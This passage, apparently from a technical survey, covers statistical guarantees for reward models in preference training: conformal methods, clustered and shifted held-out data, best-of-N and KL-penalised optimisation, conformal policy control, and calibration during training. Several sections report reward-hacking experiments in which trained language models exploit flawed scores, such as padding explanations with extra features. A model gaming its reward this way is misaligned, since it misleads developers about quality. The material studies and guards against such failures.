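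The study did not test reward models, but a reward model that approves or rejects responses would probably have the same problem. If it learned from human judgements, it would tend to score disputed responses, which one of three raters accepts, above responses that all three reject. The overall rate of wrong approvals could therefore stay within a 10% limit while the rate among disputed responses was much higher. To make the limit hold for disputed responses too, the developer needs several labels for each calibration response and must keep the individual votes. In the earlier example that required 179 cases for an 80% chance of passing, all 179 would have to be disputed responses. If a quarter of the responses that the majority rejects are disputed, the developer would need to collect about 716 majority-rejected responses with three labels each.

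For preference pairs, such a limit may be impossible to meet even with a perfect reward model. Suppose 70% of people prefer response A to response B, and a reward model correctly picks A. If the label is the majority vote of three random people, the model will disagree with it 7% of the time when the panel is unanimous and 30% of the time when it is split. If a share q of people agree with the model's choice, its error rate on split panels is 1 − q. To keep that error rate to at most 10%, the model must abstain on enough pairs that, on average, at least about 90% of people would agree with its choices on the remaining split-panel pairs.

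## Checking that the held-out sample matches the cases in use

All the guarantees so far assume that the labelled cases are exchangeable with the cases in use, and most of the high-probability ones also assume independent draws. Preference data can violate these assumptions even if the policy stays fixed. Labelled pairs can depend on one another, so that a sample contains less information than its size suggests, or they can come from a different population than the cases in use. Training a policy against the reward model causes a further shift, discussed in the next section.

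### Several pairs from one prompt

Ranking five responses to a prompt produces ten preference pairs. The pairs share a prompt, and each response appears in four of them, so a reward model that is inaccurate on the topic or scores one response wrongly will often get several pairs wrong.

Suppose 2,000 pairs come from 200 prompts, ten from each, and errors on two pairs from the same prompt have a correlation of 0.3. If the error on a single pair has variance v, the number of errors on one prompt has variance

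10v + 90 × 0.3v = 37v,

because ten pairs have 90 ordered combinations of two different pairs. With independent errors, the variance would be 10v, so clustering inflates it 3.7 times. For m pairs per prompt and a correlation of ρ, the factor is 1 + (m − 1)ρ. The 2,000 pairs therefore carry about as much information as 2,000/3.7 ≈ 540 independent ones.

If the reward model misranks 200 of the 2,000 pairs, the Clopper–Pearson formula gives an upper bound of 11.2%. But the measured error rate varies 1.9 times as much between samples as the formula assumes, so the bound falls below the true rate about 20% of the time instead of 5%.

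A developer can detect whether errors cluster within prompts by counting the prompts that have none. If each prompt has ten pairs, 10% of all pairs are wrong, and errors are independent, about 35% of prompts should have no errors. If errors on the same prompt have a correlation of 0.3, the share rises to about 64% under the beta-binomial distribution, a common model for clustered errors.

The simplest remedy is to draw one pair at random from each prompt and discard the rest. Alternatively, the developer can treat each prompt as one case whose loss is the share of its pairs that the model misranks. These losses are independent and lie between 0 and 1, so the bounds for graded losses apply. The table compares the options when the model misranks 10% of pairs, using the beta-binomial distribution and a well-chosen stake for the betting bound.

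| Data and method | 95% upper bound | Valid for new prompts? |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 pairs from 200 prompts, treated as independent | 11.2% | No |
| One random pair from each of the 200 prompts | 14.2% | Yes |
| Share of wrong pairs on each of the 200 prompts, betting bound | 13.6% | Yes |
| One pair from each of 2,000 prompts | 11.2% | Yes |

The extra nine pairs per prompt lower the bound by only 0.6 percentage points, so a developer who has not yet spent the labelling budget should spend it on new prompts.

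Clustered standard errors adjust the usual formula for correlation within clusters, but they do not provide a finite-sample guarantee. Bowyer and colleagues simulated evaluations with several questions per text passage and found that intervals based on the normal approximation had the wrong coverage in small samples, with or without this adjustment.

For conformal intervals, Lee, Barber and Willett (2023), in *Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data*, replace exchangeability with the weaker condition that the groups are exchangeable and so are the cases within each group. With K calibration groups, their method gives each group a total weight of 1/(K + 1), split equally among its cases, and gives the remaining 1/(K + 1) to an imaginary case with an infinite error. The margin is the smallest error at which the accumulated weight reaches 1 − α. For a case from a new group, coverage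 is then on average at least 1 − α and, without ties between groups, at most 1 − α + 2/(K + 1).

If every prompt contributes ten ratings, ignoring the groups hardly affects this average. With 2,000 ratings from 200 prompts, the ordinary rule with a 90% target gives the same margin as the grouped method with an 89.6% target. Ignoring the groups does more harm when a few prompts supply most of the ratings, or when the developer wants a high-probability guarantee.

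Pairs labeled by the same annotator also form a group. If five people label 400 pairs each, a correlation of just 0.02 between errors on one person's pairs inflates the variance about ninefold. The 2,000 pairs then carry as much information about annotators in general as roughly 220 independent pairs. A 90% interval for a new annotator's ratings must cover the whole scale, because the five groups have a total weight of 5/6, or 83%, which is less than 90%.

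The developer can instead limit the claim to labels from these five people. *Generalized Hierarchical Conformal Prediction* (2026) notes that earlier research treats a case from a new group and a case from a known group as separate problems. If the developer assigns each pair to one of the five at random, the ordinary bound is valid for future pairs that the same people label in the same way. The developer can compare error rates between annotators to see whether the distinction matters. With 400 pairs each and a true rate of 10%, chance produces a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points, so rates ranging from 5% to 15% would clearly indicate clustering.

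### Samples from a different population

Developers often drop pairs that annotators call ties, because their labels give little information about which response is better. Suppose such pairs make up 30% of the cases in use, and people forced to choose pick each response half the time. A reward model that misranks 10% of the other pairs then disagrees with people on 0.7 × 10% + 0.3 × 50% = 22% of all pairs. On a held-out sample without ties, the measured disagreement would be only about 10%. The annotation log should record how many pairs the developer dropped. Without a log, a warning sign is that small gaps between the reward model's scores are much rarer in the sample than in use.

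Curated benchmarks contain prompts that their makers selected or rewrote, so the error rate measured on them can be too high or too low for ordinary traffic. To check for a difference, a developer can train a classifier to tell benchmark prompts from logged ones, then test it on equal numbers of new examples of each. Accuracy clearly above 50% means that the two populations differ. Accuracy close to 50% is less informative, because the classifier may be too weak to find a difference.

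Overlap between the held-out sample and the training data makes a reward model look better than it is. If the model trained on 20% of the held-out pairs and misranks only 1% of those, but 12% of new pairs, its measured error rate is 9.8% instead of 12%. A developer can easily create overlap by accident when splitting the data by pair, because pairs from one prompt then land on both sides of the split. Splitting by prompt before training prevents this. If the held-out data comes from elsewhere, the developer can search the training set for near-duplicates of the held-out pairs and check whether the error rate is lower on pairs that have one. Reusing a held-out set to guide development has a similar effect, even if no pair enters the training data.

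A changing user population can alter both the prompts and the preferences. In the earlier example, coding prompts grew from 10% of traffic in January to 40% in March. If the model misranks 25% of coding pairs and 8% of others, its overall error rate rises from 9.7% to 14.8%. A developer could see the growth in coding prompts in the logs, but would need new labels to detect that new users ask the same questions and prefer shorter answers.

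Held-out responses from older models often make the reward model's task too easy. If the held-out pairs compare a weak model's answer with a strong one's, the better response is usually obvious, while a current policy may produce two good answers that differ only in a detail. Signs of this mismatch are wider score gaps in the held-out pairs than in pairs from the current policy, and a classifier that can distinguish the old responses from the new ones. The best remedy is to sample new responses from the current policy and have people label them.

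### Reweighting after a known change

If the developer knows how the inputs have changed, old labels can still support a guarantee. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) weights each calibration case by the probability of its input in use divided by the probability of that input in the calibration data. In the coding example, a coding pair gets a weight of 40/10 = 4 and any other pair gets 60/90 = 0.67. The method adds the new case with its own weight and an infinite error, then uses the weighted quantile of the errors as the margin.

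The resulting intervals have at least 1 − α coverage on average under three conditions. People's labels for a given input must follow the same distribution as before, every kind of input in use must have had some chance of appearing in the calibration data, and the developer must know the ratio, at least up to a constant factor. With weights by topic, the first condition also requires that the distribution of pairs within each topic has not changed, so coding prompts in March, for example, must be as hard as those in January.

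Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on noise measurements from aircraft wing sections. They resampled the test data to favour certain inputs, which reduced the coverage of ordinary 90% intervals to 82.2% on average over 5,000 trials. Weighting with the true ratio restored it to 90.8%, but coverage varied more between trials because the weights reduce the effective sample size. For 1,000 January pairs, of which 100 are about coding, the common approximation (Σw)²/Σw² gives an effective sample size of 1,000²/2,000 = 500.

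The researchers knew the ratio in this test because they had created the shift themselves. For arbitrary text, a developer usually has to estimate it, and the finite-sample guarantee does not cover errors in the estimate. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Conformal Policy Control* that when only the policy changes and the environment stays the same, the ratio is known exactly. According to Angelopoulos and colleagues, Podkopaev and Ramdas developed a version for label shift, where the mix of labels changes but the distribution of inputs for each label stays the same.

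For an error rate, a developer can also combine separate bounds for each topic. Suppose the January sample has 25 errors on 100 coding pairs and 72 on 900 others. A union bound over the two groups gives upper bounds of 34.7% and 10.0%, which hold jointly with 95% confidence. The March error rate is therefore at most 0.4 × 34.7% + 0.6 × 10.0% = 19.9%, if nothing changed within either topic. Most of the gap between this bound and the estimated 14.8% comes from having only 100 coding pairs.

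### Bounding the effect of a small change

A developer who cannot describe a shift may still be willing to assume that it is small. The total variation distance between two populations is the largest difference in any event's probability between them. An error by a fixed reward model is an event, so the model's error rates on the two populations differ by at most this distance. If the held-out sample gives an upper bound of 11.7% on the error rate, and the population of cases in use is within 2 percentage points of the population sampled, the bound for the cases in use is 13.7%.

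For larger shifts, the bound is too cautious to be useful. In the coding example, the distance is 30 percentage points even if nothing changed within each topic, so the bound rises to 41.7%, while the actual rate is 14.8%. The developer also cannot verify the assumption by training a classifier to tell the two populations apart, because poor accuracy does not show that the distance is small. If the classifier achieves 75% accuracy on equal numbers from both populations, the distance is probably at least about 50 points.

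Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, prove a similar result for conformal intervals whose calibration cases have weights wᵢ between 0 and 1, fixed in advance. Coverage is at least

1 − α − Σ wᵢdᵢ/(1 + Σ wᵢ),

where dᵢ is the total variation distance between the data in their original order and the data with case i and the new case swapped. If the cases are independent, dᵢ is at most twice the distance between the populations that those two cases come from. Setting every weight to 1 gives the result for ordinary conformal prediction. *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) uses the same framework.

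These weights only need to favour cases that probably resemble the new one, whereas the ratios of Tibshirani and colleagues have to match the shift. They also don't reduce coverage if the data turn out to be exchangeable. For example, a developer who expects gradual drift could multiply the weight by 0.99 for each step into the past. If the population moves by at most 0.01 percentage points per case, coverage falls by at most 2 points. If it changed abruptly 300 cases ago, coverage falls by at most 4.9 points, however large the change was. The drawback is that the effective sample size is only about 200, even with a much longer history.

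On 3,444 measurements of electricity transfers between two Australian states, ordinary 90% intervals covered 85.2% of outcomes and the weighted intervals covered 89.0%. When Barber and colleagues shuffled the data, the ordinary intervals covered 89.9%, so the shortfall came from changes over time. A numerical guarantee requires a limit on how fast preferences will drift, and a developer cannot get that limit from the theorem.

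### Adjusting the intervals as labels arrive

Adaptive conformal inference needs no such limit. It uses a steady supply of labels to correct the intervals. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, replace the fixed α with a value that changes after each case:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ),

where errₜ is 1 if the interval missed the label and 0 otherwise, and γ is a step size. With α = 10% and γ = 0.005, a miss lowers αₜ by 0.45 percentage points, which widens the next interval, and a hit raises it by 0.05 points. One miss therefore cancels nine hits.

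If αₜ falls below 0, the method returns every possible label and cannot miss. If it rises above 1, the method returns an empty set and must miss. So αₜ can never move far outside the range from 0 to 1, which forces the average miss rate towards α. After T cases, the two differ by at most

[max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ]/(Tγ),

whatever happens to the population. Starting from α₁ = 10% with γ = 0.005, this is 18.1 percentage points after 1,000 labels and 1.8 after 10,000.

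The guarantee covers only the long-run average. A method that covered every label for nine weeks and none in the tenth would also have a 10% miss rate. A larger γ tightens the bound and speeds up the response to change, but *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) notes that it can make coverage oscillate. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) gives results for shorter periods, but turning them into a statement about coverage requires assuming smoothness.

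Labels are also harder to obtain for reward models than for the stock market tests that Gibbs and Candès ran, where each day's prices supplied the answer. If people label a random 5% of cases, the developer can update αₜ only on those, so 10,000 updates require 200,000 cases.

### An experiment with transfers between datasets

Kotte tested fixed and adaptive thresholds on abrupt shifts from one dataset to another. None of the systems was a reward model, but the task of accepting or declining outputs is the same. In some tests, language models extracted names from news articles and then from social media posts or Wikipedia. In others, they answered trivia questions and then questions people had typed into Google. Kotte calibrated an abstention threshold on the first dataset and applied it to the second, with a target of at most 10% average loss among accepted outputs. There were 16 such transfers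 across models and datasets.

The fixed threshold violated the target on 14 of them, as did the adaptive threshold at each of seven step sizes. The few successes involved declining almost every case. With no cases declined, the average loss on the new datasets was 40% to 84%, so even a perfect confidence score would have had to decline 33% to 82% of cases to meet the target.

The adaptive result is weaker evidence about adaptive methods in general than it appears from the count. The update counts an abstention as zero loss, so at best it controls the average loss over all cases, while the target concerned only accepted outputs. The rule as written also moves the threshold the wrong way, because it accepts outputs that score above the threshold but lowers the threshold when the loss is too high. Some results are consistent with the rule as written, such as a model that accepted 99% of outputs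 with an average loss of 53%. But in a milder test that split datasets by item order, the adaptive rule reduced violations from 15 of 25 to 1 of 25, so the code may differ from the description.

Kotte also tested a monitor that receives the correct answer for every past case, including those it declined. It uses a threshold for accepting outputs only if an upper bound on the past average loss is below the target. No threshold met this condition on any of the 16 transfers, so the monitor declined every output and had no violations. It was more useful on easier data, accepting 65% of outputs in one test of structured data extraction with a 10% target.

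Kotte concludes that control under arbitrary shift is possible with full feedback but not with feedback on accepted outputs alone, because an adversary could make the first accepted output wrong. But the same adversary would defeat the full-feedback monitor, which also has to decide before it sees the answer. The monitor's theorem bounds the average expected loss on past cases at each threshold, and the next case could be different.

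### What fresh labels can show

No calculation on a January sample can show whether preferences will stay constant until March or reverse in February, because the sample would look the same either way. The developer could compare early January with late January, but this would detect only changes that had already begun. Barber and colleagues note that, without further assumptions, no method can guarantee coverage on a new population that bears no resemblance to the old one.

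Unlabelled cases from March can show that the inputs have changed, but not whether people still judge them the same way. To find that out, the developer has to label a random sample of March cases. If the claim covers all traffic, the sample should include cases on which the system abstained. It should not rely on users who volunteer feedback, since they may differ from those who don't. An exact binomial bound on the new sample then applies to March without assuming that March resembles January.

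A small fresh sample can reveal a large change. Suppose the January upper bound on the error rate was 11.7% and the model misranks 20 of 100 pairs from March. The 95% lower bound on the March error rate is 13.7%, so the January bound no longer holds for the cases in use. But a sample this small can easily miss a smaller change. With 100 pairs, the lower bound exceeds 11.7% only if there are at least 18 errors, which happens about 22% of the time if the true rate has risen to 14.8%. Finding no significant increase therefore doesn't justify keeping the old certificate. The developer needs enough new labels for the upper bound to meet the target again.

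Regular sampling keeps the evidence recent, but each certificate describes a period that has passed. To apply last week's bound to this week's cases, the developer must still assume that little has changed. If all the weekly bounds in a year must hold at once, they need a union bound, just as bounds for separate groups do.

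## What survives when a policy is optimised against the reward model

When traffic drifts, the new cases may be easier or harder for the reward model, but optimisation tends to favour responses that the model overrates. Best-of-N sampling and reinforcement learning both favour high-scoring responses, and a response can score highly because it is good or because its score is too high. Prinster and colleagues relate this to the optimizer's curse, a result from decision theory. Even if the estimates for many options are right on average, the highest estimate tends to be too high.

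Suppose the quality of responses and the reward model's errors are independent and normally distributed, each with a standard deviation of 1 point. The best-scoring of 64 responses scores about 3.3 points above average, and half of that is error. A held-out sample of ordinary responses would show an average error of zero. Choosing the top-scoring response still helps in this example, because the other half is a real gain in quality. It can do harm when the reward model makes rare but large mistakes.

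### Choosing the best of N responses

Let A be any set of responses to a prompt, and let p be the probability that one response from the policy falls in A. Best-of-N sampling returns one of its N samples, so it can return a response in A only if at least one sample is in A. The chance of that is

1 − (1 − p)^N ≤ Np.

Best-of-N sampling raises the probability of any set of responses at most N-fold, however bad the reward model is. The selected response can be in the set only if at least one of the N samples is. If each independent sample is in the set with probability p, this happens with probability 1 − (1 − p)^N, which is at most Np. If p differs between prompts, the bound still holds with the average p, because 1 − (1 − p)^N is concave in p.

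A reward model can reach this limit by giving the top scores to everything in A. Suppose it does this for a bad 1% of responses and ranks all others perfectly. With N = 64, the system returns a bad response 1 − 0.99⁶⁴ = 47% of the time. This model would still look excellent on held-out data, because it misranks a random pair only if the pair contains a bad response, which happens about 2% of the time. With 20 errors in 1,000 pairs, the 95% upper bound on its pairwise error rate is 2.9%.

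The table adds a measure of quality. The quality of the good responses has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and each bad response has a quality of −3.

| N | Chance of returning a bad response | Average quality of the returned response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | −0.03 |
| 4 | 3.9% | 0.87 |
| 16 | 14.9% | 1.06 |
| 64 | 47.4% | −0.19 |
| 256 | 92.4% | −2.56 |

At N = 64, the system does worse than it would by returning a random response. The benefit of more samples grows slowly, while the risk at first grows almost in proportion to N. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) proves that when quality is normally distributed, even a perfect selector gains at most √(2 ln N) standard deviations over a random choice.

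The N-fold limit also gives a guarantee that still holds after selection. The developer has people judge single responses from the original policy, computes an upper bound U on the share that are bad, and reports 1 − (1 − U)^N as the upper bound for best-of-N sampling. To certify that best-of-64 sampling returns a bad response at most 1% of the time, the developer needs 19,077 responses without a bad one, compared with 299 for the policy without selection. Selection can weaken a bound on the pairwise error rate more. If both responses in a pair come from best-of-N sampling, selection can raise the probability of a misranked pair by a factor of N², which is 4,096 for N = 64.

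For ratings, the developer can use the squared error instead. Let w be the likelihood ratio, the probability of a response under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one, and let e be the reward model's error on that response. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the new policy's average absolute error is

E_old[w|e|] ≤ √(E_old[w²] × E_old[e²]).

E_old[w²] is called the coverage coefficient. For best-of-N sampling without ties, it equals N²/(2N − 1), or 32.3 for N = 64. If the root-mean-square error is 0.3 rating points on ordinary responses, the average error on selected responses is therefore at most 1.7 points. Held-out ratings on a fixed scale can bound the squared error, so this bound can also be a finite-sample guarantee.

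According to *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025), coverage and the reward model's squared error limit how well any method can perform when it selects among responses from a fixed policy. In *Privacy Without Regret*, Jain, Bhattad and Chowdhury (2026) restate this limit as a formula. Any such method will, in some cases, fall short of a comparison policy by at least ¼√(Cs²), where C is the comparison policy's coverage coefficient and s² is the reward model's mean squared error.

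### Training with a KL penalty

Reinforcement learning has no N to limit it. Developers usually restrain it with a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of ln w over the new policy's responses and is measured in nats. In the form given in the survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, training maximises the average score minus τ times the KL divergence from the starting policy π₀. The best possible policy is then

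π(y|x) = π₀(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/τ)/Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Best-of-N sampling can produce the same policy. Jain and colleagues prove that if a system adds random noise from a Gumbel distribution with scale τ to each score before picking the highest, its output approaches this formula as N grows.

Each additional τ of score multiplies a response's relative probability by e, or about 2.7. Suppose all good responses have the same score and the bad 1% score 4.5τ higher. The bad responses' share then rises from 1% to 48%, about the same as with best-of-64 sampling. At 10τ, it exceeds 99%. When all scores lie in a range of width W, no set of responses can become more than e^(W/τ) times as probable as before, but this limit is rarely useful; for W = 1 and τ = 0.05, it is 485 million.

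A limit on the KL divergence itself gives a tighter bound. If a set has probability p under the old policy and q under the new one, then

q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)) ≤ KL.

The left-hand side is the same comparison of two coins as in the kl bound for graded losses. For p = 1%, a divergence of 1.5 nats allows q to reach 47%, and 4.6 nats allow the policy to produce only bad responses. Even if the developer has certified that at most 0.1% of the starting policy's responses are bad, a policy one nat away could produce bad responses 22% of the time.

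These are worst cases, and a policy can move several nats without producing more bad responses. But the KL divergence measures only how far the policy has moved, not whether the reward model is right about the responses it moved towards.

### How far old labels reach

A developer who has both policies knows the likelihood ratio exactly and can use it to weight conformal prediction. The method still fails when the policies are far apart, because few of the old responses resemble the new ones.

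With n old labels, the effective sample size is about n/E_old[w²]. The average of w² under the old policy equals the average of w under the new one. By Jensen's inequality, the average of w is at least e raised to the average of ln w, which is the KL divergence. Therefore

effective sample size ≤ n × e^(−KL).

With 10,000 labels, the effective sample size is at most 498 at 3 nats, 67 at 5 nats and 0.45 at 10 nats, so for a policy 10 nats away, the labels carry less information than a single fresh one. Small changes can add up to such distances in long responses, since an average of 0.05 nats per token gives 10 nats over 200 tokens. The effective sample size is often smaller than this limit. If the scores are normally distributed and training reaches the optimum in the formula above, it is n × e^(−2KL).

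The problem can be invisible in the labelled sample. Suppose half of the new policy's responses are of a kind that the old policy produced once in a million times, and the other half are distributed like the old policy's. A sample of 10,000 old responses has a 99% chance of containing none of the rare kind. Every response in the sample then has a weight of 0.5, and because the weights are equal, the usual formula gives an effective sample size of 10,000. The developer can catch this by checking the average weight, which should be close to 1 but is 0.5 here.

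### Conformal policy control

The strongest positive result limits the policy instead of stretching the labels. In conformal policy control, which Prinster and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, a developer starts with a safe policy π₀ and an optimised policy π. The method deploys a restricted policy, which produces each response with a probability proportional to

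min(π(y|x), β × π₀(y|x)).

The number β caps the likelihood ratio before the probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1. A very small β gives the safe policy, and a very large one gives the optimised policy.

To choose β, the developer needs labelled responses from the safe policy, each with a loss between 0 and a known maximum B. The method tries values of β from the smallest upwards. For each value, it weights each labelled loss by how much more likely the response is under the restricted policy than under the safe one, and adds an imaginary new case with the largest possible weight and a loss of B. It stops when the weighted average exceeds α and uses the last β before that.

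Suppose an optimised policy produces bad responses 47% of the time and the safe policy 1% of the time. Suppose also that 10 of 1,000 labelled responses from the safe policy are bad, α is 10%, and the likelihood ratio has one value for all bad responses and another for all good ones. The search then stops at β = 5.3, and the restricted policy produces bad responses 9.2% of the time.

The system can generate these responses by rejection sampling, without calculating the rescaled probabilities. It draws a response from the optimised policy and keeps it with probability βπ₀/π, capped at 1. If it rejects the response, it draws again. In the example, it keeps every good response and 11% of the bad ones, so it needs an average of 1.7 draws for each response it keeps.

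The number of labels limits how far the restricted policy can move from the safe policy. Even if none of the 1,000 labelled responses is bad, the imaginary case keeps the rescaled likelihood ratio below about nα/(1 − α) = 111, so the KL divergence is at most 4.7 nats. Suppose an optimised policy 10 nats away almost always gives responses that the safe policy gives only once in 22,000 samples. The restricted policy can give those responses at most 0.5% of the time, so it keeps little of what training changed.

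The guarantee is an average over calibration sets and new cases:

expected loss ≤ α + max(α, B − α) × ε.

Here ε measures stability as the average relative change in β when one calibration case replaces another. With α = 10%, B = 1 and ε = 2%, the bound is 11.8%. The method does not require a monotone loss because β controls the policy rather than the loss.

Several assumptions remain. The safe policy's true risk must be at most α, which the developer has to know or establish separately. The prompts must keep coming from the same distribution, and people must judge a given response the same way as before. The developer must also be able to compute the probability of each response under both policies. The cap guarantees that the restricted policy changes smoothly with β, but ε still depends on the data, and the theorem does not give a value for it.

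The theorem also assumes exact weights. After several rounds of training, computing the exact weights requires summing over every possible order of the data, so Prinster and colleagues treat the earlier policies as one mixture. They also estimate the largest weight from a sample, which might not include it. The published experiments therefore test an approximation of the procedure in the theorem.

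In one experiment, a model chose which data points to label next in three datasets, covering robot arms, aircraft noise and medical spending. It started with 48 data points, about ten of them for calibration, and added ten more. The method kept the rate of forbidden choices at the 20% target while prediction error fell, in some cases to a lower level than without the restriction.

A harder test used a 14-million-parameter language model to design sequences in a simulated version of protein engineering. Without the restriction, over 80% of its designs soon broke the rules for a feasible sequence. The method controlled this rate, and some restricted policies found slightly better designs than unrestricted ones because they wasted fewer attempts, but these gains occurred at targets that allowed more than 60% of designs to be infeasible. Prinster and colleagues' experiment on medical question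 answering tests a related method for setting thresholds, not policy control.

The method controls the loss that people measured, under the restricted policy. If that loss is 1 for a harmful response, the guarantee covers harmful responses but not failures that the labels leave out. The method does not make the reward model more accurate.

### Calibration during training

Other methods calibrate only part of the training process and so give a narrower guarantee. *STAR-GRPO* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2026) scores each response in two ways and reduces the response's influence on training if the training score is unusually far above the other score. It sets the threshold for this gap by split conformal prediction on trusted responses. If a new trusted response is exchangeable with the calibration responses, the method wrongly reduces its influence with probability at most α.

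This guarantee bounds false alarms, but not missed hacks or the quality of the trained policy. Tian and colleagues prove that if a hack raises both scores equally, no test based on the difference between them can detect it better than guessing. They also extend the false-alarm bound to later rounds by adding a term for how far the trusted responses have shifted, but the developer has to assume a limit on that shift. UARM's coverage theorem also relies on an assumption about the policy's new responses, and training can break that assumption.

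The method can still help in practice. On medical questions, the average score from an independent judge rose from 0.271 to 0.317, and the share of responses that overclaimed fell from 24.6% to 22.0%. The false-alarm guarantee does not cover this experiment, because Tian and colleagues used a fixed reference instead of calibrating the threshold.

### Accuracy and the speed of training

*No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026), a survey of about 150 methods for judging robot behaviour, distinguishes three ways to validate a judge: comparing its verdicts with human labels, measuring the performance of a policy trained with it, and searching for inputs that it scores wrongly. A held-out error bound is the first kind of validation, and experiments show that it does not determine the results of the other two.

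Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, show that a perfectly accurate reward model can train a policy very slowly. Reinforcement learning makes a response more likely when its score is above the policy's average. If the responses the policy usually writes have nearly the same score, the updates are small, even if the reward model ranks the responses perfectly. Razin and colleagues measure this spread by the reward variance, which is the variance of the scores across the policy's responses to a prompt. They prove that the time needed to improve the policy by a given amount is at least proportional to the reward variance raised to the power −1/3. Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 therefore makes this minimum time ten times as long.

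Researchers tested the theory on a 2.8-billion-parameter policy. They used ArmoRM, a strong existing reward model, in place of human judgement so that they could measure the true reward. They trained five reward models on preference pairs, varying the share that came from the policy's own responses. The other pairs came from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. They built a sixth reward model by compressing ArmoRM's scores without changing their order.

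| Reward model | Accuracy on UltraFeedback pairs | Accuracy on the policy's own responses | Reward variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pairs from the policy | 76.2% | 58.7% | 0.314 |
| Half of prompts with pairs from the policy | 75.8% | 64.0% | 0.555 |
| All prompts with pairs from the policy | 63.0% | 66.0% | 0.630 |
| ArmoRM with compressed scores | 100% | 100% | 0.111 |

The compressed model improved the policy's true reward much more slowly than less accurate models did. Across the six models, the gain in true reward after one pass through the data correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and at −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own responses. The average of reward variance and accuracy predicted the gain best, with a correlation of 0.94. The negative correlation with accuracy does not establish a general rule, because there were only six models and the artificial one pulls that correlation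 down. With longer training, less accurate models can lose their lead, because the true reward of policies trained with them levels off sooner and may then fall.

Among the five trained models in the table, the one with the highest accuracy on UltraFeedback had the lowest accuracy on the policy's own responses. A certificate based on a tight bound from UltraFeedback pairs would therefore have favoured that model. Razin and colleagues found that models with this pattern worked poorly for training policies and tended to cause reward hacking.

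Compressed scores would not matter for best-of-N sampling, which uses only their order, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice there. An accuracy certificate can therefore mean different things depending on how the developer uses the scores.

### Reward hacking measured exactly

Studies of reward hacking usually have to estimate the true reward. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) describes a task where a program can compute the true reward exactly. A set of rules allows or blocks an action by an AI agent, based on ten features such as the tool and the user's role. A 4-billion-parameter language model has to explain the decision by naming the features that caused it. There are only 124,416 combinations of feature values, so a program can work out which features caused each decision and score each explanation for naming those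 and no others.

Arunkumar and colleagues trained the language model with this exact score and with flawed scores, most of them simple programs. Before training, they measured each flawed score's selection error, a pairwise error rate. It is the share of pairs of test explanations in which the score ranks the worse one higher, with ties counted as half. The language model started with a true score of 0.731 on rules not used in training. Where the table gives two results, they come from two training runs.

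| Score used in training | Selection error before training | True score after training |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0% | 0.838 and 0.905 |
| Rewards naming the relevant features, with no penalty for extra ones | 13.2% | 0.692 |
| Exact, but misreads each feature 15% of the time | 14.3% | 0.678 and 0.648 |
| Rewards features that are enough to determine the decision | 20.8% | 0.667 and 0.639 |
| Checks only whether the decision is right | 50.4% | 0.714 |

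The score in the fourth row shows reward hacking most clearly. Naming more features can never make the list less sufficient, so the model learned to pad its explanations. In the first run, the flawed score reached 0.940 while the true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667. Late in training, explanations typically named eight features when three determined the decision.

The score that checked only the decision had by far the highest error rate but did less harm than the others. The model's decisions were almost always right, so all its explanations got the same score and the model learned nothing from 137 of the 150 training steps. How much harm errors do therefore depends on whether training can exploit them. An LLM judge with a selection error of 9.0% on the training task did no measurable harm, ending at 0.865.

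Arunkumar and colleagues argue that scores that overrate explanations do more damage than scores that underrate them. They multiplied each selection error by the share of training steps that had any effect. For the same value of this product, overrating did 2.3 times as much damage as underrating. However, the score that misread features did about as much total damage as the one that ignored extra features.

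In ten further runs with a second implementation, the padded explanations always ended with a lower true score than explanations trained on the exact score, as in the original experiment, and in seven runs the difference exceeded two standard errors. But the loss was only 0.017 to 0.096, compared with 0.218 originally, and the researchers could not explain why it was smaller. The task is also narrow, so these figures do not predict how much damage a learned reward model would do on other tasks.

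### Fresh labels from the final policy

A developer can get an ordinary guarantee again by collecting new labels after training. The developer freezes the final policy, draws new prompts from the source of interest, samples pairs of responses and has people compare them. Because the policy is fixed and the new labels did not influence it, the exact binomial bound applies however far the policy moved during training. If the reward model misranks 300 of 1,000 new pairs, its error rate on such pairs is at most 32.5% with 95% confidence.

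If the developer cares about the policy's behaviour, human labels on the optimised policy's outputs can bound that directly, so the reward model needs no certificate of its own.

The main drawback is that every policy needs its own labels. Suppose a developer trains policies with five different KL penalties and wants to deploy one that fails at most 10% of the time. As with five groups, each policy then needs 287 labels to have an 80% chance of passing if its true failure rate is 5%, so the five need 1,435 in total. Prinster and colleagues make the same point about tuning such penalties, since each setting produces a different policy that has to be tested on its own outputs. If the developer uses the labels to retrain the reward model and optimises again, the next policy needs a new set.

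The guarantee also applies only to the policy as tested. Adding best-of-64 sampling creates a new policy and could raise a 1% failure rate to 47%. If the certified failure rate is at most 5% and further training moves the policy by only 0.02 nats, the rate could rise as high as 9.9% under the KL inequality.

Fresh labels also don't correct mistakes that the reward model shares with the annotators. If both favour long answers, training will make the policy's answers longer, and the annotators may approve them even when they are no better.
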